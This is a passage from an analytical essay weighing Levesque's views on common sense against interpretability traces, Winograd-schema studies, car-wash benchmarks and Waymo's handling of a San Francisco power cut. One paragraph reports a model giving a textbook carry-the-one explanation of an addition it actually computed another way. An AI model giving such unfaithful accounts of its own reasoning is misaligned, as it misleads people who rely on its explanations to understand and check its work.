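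In one experiment, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas, although the trace also contained a more direct link from Dallas to Austin.

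This counts as "making it", at least for this question. It resembles Levesque's styrofoam example, in which changing what a reader knows changes the answer. It also fits part of his knowledge representation hypothesis, since the Texas features both stand for something an outsider can interpret and affect what the system does. But nobody wrote those features in, and the model did not apply explicit rules of logic to them. The result weakens his claim that symbolic knowledge is the only available basis for such behaviour, but supports his view that intelligent behaviour depends on stored knowledge.

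The evidence is limited. The researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Neither this experiment nor the next involved a Winograd schema. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult and that Anthropic's team is now concentrating on more immediate safety work.

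The other experiment examined addition, Levesque's own example. The model added 36 and 59 in two parts rather than working from right to left and carrying the one. One set of features estimated the total as somewhere near 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the answer must end in 5. The model answered 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

By Levesque's standard, this is closer to adding than to looking up the answer. The model splits the problem into parts and combines the results, and its handling of the last digits resembles the ten-by-ten table in his pamphlet. A model could memorise the sums of all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, but the trace shows it doing more than recalling a total. The method does not extend to longer sums as easily as the pamphlet's does. With ten-digit numbers, the last digit would settle the answer only if the estimate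 were accurate to within about five in several billion. For such sums, a model can instead write out the schoolbook steps or use a calculator.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones and carrying the one. It had really computed the sum, but its explanation was faked, or at least copied from how people describe addition. Kocijan and colleagues recall that Charles Ortiz and others suggested in 2013 that systems taking the Winograd test should have to explain their choice of referent, to guard against systems succeeding without common sense. As the addition example shows, a fluent explanation would have been weak evidence of how the system chose.

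## The case that the test was beaten but common sense was not

In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis that clever techniques would beat the Winograd schemas without understanding. In the email, which Kocijan and colleagues reprint, he objected that the test was too narrow. He called Winograd's sentence a great example but only one type among thousands, and he doubted that a prize for solving it would lead anyone to take on language understanding as a whole. In 2012 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier asked the test's designers whether passing it would, by itself, convince them that a system was intelligent. Ed Hovy, another researcher, guessed that a smart graduate student could beat the test with the right resources, and a graduate student, Vid Kocijan, did build the first system to do much better than chance.

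Kocijan and his co-authors concluded that the challenge had met its aims of being easy for people and easy to grade, but not its third aim of adequately testing commonsense reasoning. One reason is that the schemas cover too little. Only one deals with what people believe about other people's beliefs, and hardly any draw on practical crafts such as knitting. The other reason is that a model might use a piece of knowledge only to resolve pronouns. A person who knows that large things don't fit in small containers can use this to load a van or follow a film, as well as to understand the trophy sentence. Researchers have since tested in several ways whether language models can do the same.

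### Shortcuts in the schemas

The simplest suspicion is that models answer from word associations. Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that this would work for 37 of the 273 sentences in WSC273. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and "it" has to be repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so a program can choose the roof without working out what happened.

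However, the sentences that Trichelair's group flagged explain very little of the models' success. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande and got 89.7% on the whole set and 89.5% without those sentences.

Elazar's group also looked for subtler cues by deleting parts of the sentences. With both candidates removed, the trophy example becomes "doesn't fit into because it is too large", which nobody could answer. RoBERTa still chose correctly 61% of the time on these fragments, and 65% when it saw only the half of the sentence containing the pronoun. So some cues survived the designers' screening, but they fall well short of explaining a score near 90%.

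The same researchers then gave credit only when a model answered both versions of a schema correctly. RoBERTa's score dropped from 89.7% to 79.4%, mostly because the scoring was stricter. A system that gets each sentence right 89.7% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get both right about 80% of the time (0.897² ≈ 0.80). Guessing would earn 25% under this rule.

Their result for models without fine-tuning is more serious. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and asked the model to choose the special word, as in "because the trophy is too ___", with "large" and "small" as the options. Under the stricter scoring, every model they tried performed at chance. They concluded that models had learned most of their apparent common sense from the thousands of practice questions. But they tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are small by later standards. GPT-3 scored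 well on WSC273 without such practice, although its training text included some of the questions.

Rewording the questions also lowers scores. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) rewrote WinoGrande's validation questions so that the blank came at the end of the sentence. Every model did worse on average, and the score of the best, Llama 2 70B, fell from 78% to 70%. On 100 sentences from the original Winograd challenge, its score fell from 88% to 66%.

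Memorisation may account for part of the larger drop, because one large public collection of training text contains 58% of the original schema sentences. It doesn't account for the drop on WinoGrande, where the Pythia models also lost accuracy even though their training text contained none of the validation questions.

But the rewording forced a change in scoring, which Gevers and colleagues acknowledge could explain the drop. With the blank at the end, no words follow the candidates, so the researchers had to compare the probabilities of the candidates themselves. They consider this the better measure, but it can again penalise rarer words. The drop therefore shows that scores depend on how the models are tested, and is weaker evidence about whether they reason.

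Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found clearer signs that language models rely on word association. They used pairs of odd sentences, such as one in which an explorer gives a car a parking ticket and one in which a brake does. The first event is unlikely and the second is impossible, but "brake" is more closely related to "car". In such pairs, every model tested gave the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half the time, and larger models were often no better than smaller ones. These were base models, trained only to predict text, and such a model might still answer, if asked, that brakes can't issue parking tickets. But the result bears on the worry that a system trained on text learns which words go together more readily than which events are possible.

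### Whether good scores carry over

If tests like WinoGrande measure common sense, models that do well on them should also do well on other tasks that need it. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked this with 23 open models, four well-known commonsense tests and eight other tasks.

Scores on the commonsense tests reliably predicted performance on only a few of the other tasks. These included judging whether a sequence of physical events is plausible and working out what a character falsely believes, where the ranking of models closely matched their ranking on WinoGrande (a correlation of 0.88). The scores poorly predicted how well models handled sarcasm or inferred a speaker's emotions. On average, a model's rank among the 23 changed by six places between a commonsense test and one of the other tasks.

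Some of the successful predictions may reflect general ability. Once the researchers allowed for each model's size, its family and its scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. With so few models, though, the analysis could easily have missed a real connection.

The models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters and came from families such as Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and the much older OPT. None was near the frontier in 2026, and one of the eight tasks had only 31 questions. Gevers and Daelemans give a good reason not to treat a WinoGrande score as a measure of common sense in general, but they do not show how much common sense the best models have.

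### The car wash question

A better test of those models began as a joke question that spread on social media in February 2026: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? All four chatbots in the original post said to walk, which would leave the car at home. The company Opper AI then tried the question on 53 models, and only five got it right every time.

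In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that even the right answer is ambiguous evidence. A model may answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car must be at the car wash, or because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to this sort of question. One can tell which by removing the need for the car. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, a model that understands the situation will switch to "walk".

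They built a set of 100 such pairs, called CORE-100. Each is a minimal pair, meaning two test questions that differ in one small fact which should reverse the answer. In one, a person has a couch to move, which is too heavy to carry. Changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the difficulty, so carrying it becomes the sensible choice. The measure is selectivity:

selectivity = P(constrained action, constraint present) − P(constrained action, constraint absent)

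The constrained action respects the hidden requirement, such as driving to the car wash or not trying to carry the couch. A perfect model has a selectivity of 1, while a model that always chooses the constrained action has a selectivity of 0, even though it gets every constrained question right.

| | Constrained action when needed | Constrained action when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
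| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

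Li and colleagues stress that nine of the ten models are less selective than people. That is true, but the comparison somewhat overstates how well people do. The human figure comes from the same raters whose answers were used to choose the scenarios, and the test kept only those where at least four out of five raters agreed. A new group of people would probably do a little worse. The margins of error for the top four models all include the human figure, so the best models seem to be about as good as people at this test. Others, including some from leading developers, are well behind.

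Most of the models' mistakes on CORE-100 come from applying a constraint that isn't there. The original car-wash mistake persists mainly on questions with what the researchers call presence constraints, where something has to be at the destination. In a separate 500-prompt test of 14 models, average accuracy on these was 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for other kinds of hidden constraint. Individual models ranged from 29% for Llama 4 Scout to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the presence questions in CORE-100, GPT-5.4 answered only 47% correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes.

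An experiment on seven open models suggests how the mistake arises. Researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model preferred walking. Distance is irrelevant once one realises that the car must come along, but in all seven models the preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Having a car to wash shifted the models somewhat towards driving at every distance, but usually not enough to make them choose it at 50 or 100 metres. GPT-OSS-120B did choose driving, largely because it had little preference for walking anywhere.

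This looks like weighing cues, which is far from the reasoning Levesque had in mind, where a single fact can settle the matter. But the researchers measured each model's preference directly, without letting it write out any reasoning first. A model that reasons before answering may override its initial preference.

### Knowledge that models have but do not use

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested newer models and got much lower scores. Each of their 1,145 tasks is a request for help with something impossible, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and includes prices, distances and schedules that tempt the model to calculate. To pass, a model has to object to the plan instead of working out the details. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 55% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 46%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most selective model on CORE-100, in 14%.

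These percentages are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote the tasks until they fooled a strong model and discarded those that didn't. The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro's two results is more informative. CORE-100 offers two labelled options, which makes it clear that there is a choice to make. In the other test, the model has to detect and report the problem without that prompt. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026.

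The models often had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. In a third of all the tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro showed some awareness of the problem but went along with the request anyway. When Wu and colleagues took the cases where four other models had done this and asked about the relevant fact on its own, without a plan to complete, over 90% of the failures disappeared.

The wording around a question can matter just as much. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100 when given short instructions on how to structure its reasoning. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, it was right in none of 20 trials with one version and 6 of 20 with another. The study did not check whether the model would switch to "walk" when the car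 could stay at home, so even the perfect score needs some caution. Li and colleagues used their paired questions to test three general-purpose reasoning prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity.

These failures partly fit Levesque's account of intelligence, since a model that has learned that electric cars don't take petrol, but still plans a refuelling stop, is not making good use of its knowledge. But he expected systems that learn from data to fail because they had never encountered a situation, and washing a car is a very common one. The models had learned the relevant fact from text but failed to apply it when something more prominent suggested a different answer.

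His remedy doesn't clearly address this either. A knowledge base could store the fact that a car wash needs a car, but the language model in effect stores it already. The hard part is recognising which of many facts matters now, and GOFAI never solved that problem on a large scale. People also overlook the obvious when a question misleads them, so an occasional lapse doesn't prove that common sense is missing. But a change of wording easily causes such lapses in the models, and that does count against them.

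Levesque does not seem to have commented publicly on language models since *Machines Like Us* came out in 2022, so others have made the argument that results like these vindicate him.

### Driving and autonomy

A power cut on 20 December 2025 tested Levesque's long-tail argument about driving when it put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

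Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote centre for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the replies were late, and the cars waited in the road.

This supports Levesque up to a point. The designers had prepared for a dark traffic light, but not for hundreds failing together. A human driver stuck at a junction would soon have realized that waiting was making things worse. But the harm was mostly traffic jams, which is not enough to outweigh all the days of ordinary driving.

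In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same cities. Those miles must have included many odd events, so a car evidently doesn't need full common sense to drive more safely than people do on average. The study covers too few miles to show much about fatal crashes. American drivers have roughly one per 100 million miles, so human drivers might also have driven 56.7 million miles without one.

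Levesque advised withholding autonomy from systems that fail in strange conditions, and Waymo had partly followed this advice by having its cars request confirmation from a person when they were uncertain. The power cut exposed a weakness, because an emergency that makes one car request help is likely to make hundreds do the same, and there may not be enough people to respond. Waymo then gave its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which means relying more on the cars' own decisions.

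The advice is harder to follow with language models because it assumes that people can tell which conditions are strange. A driver can see that the traffic lights are out, but someone asking a model about a trip to the car wash has no sign that its answer may leave out the car.
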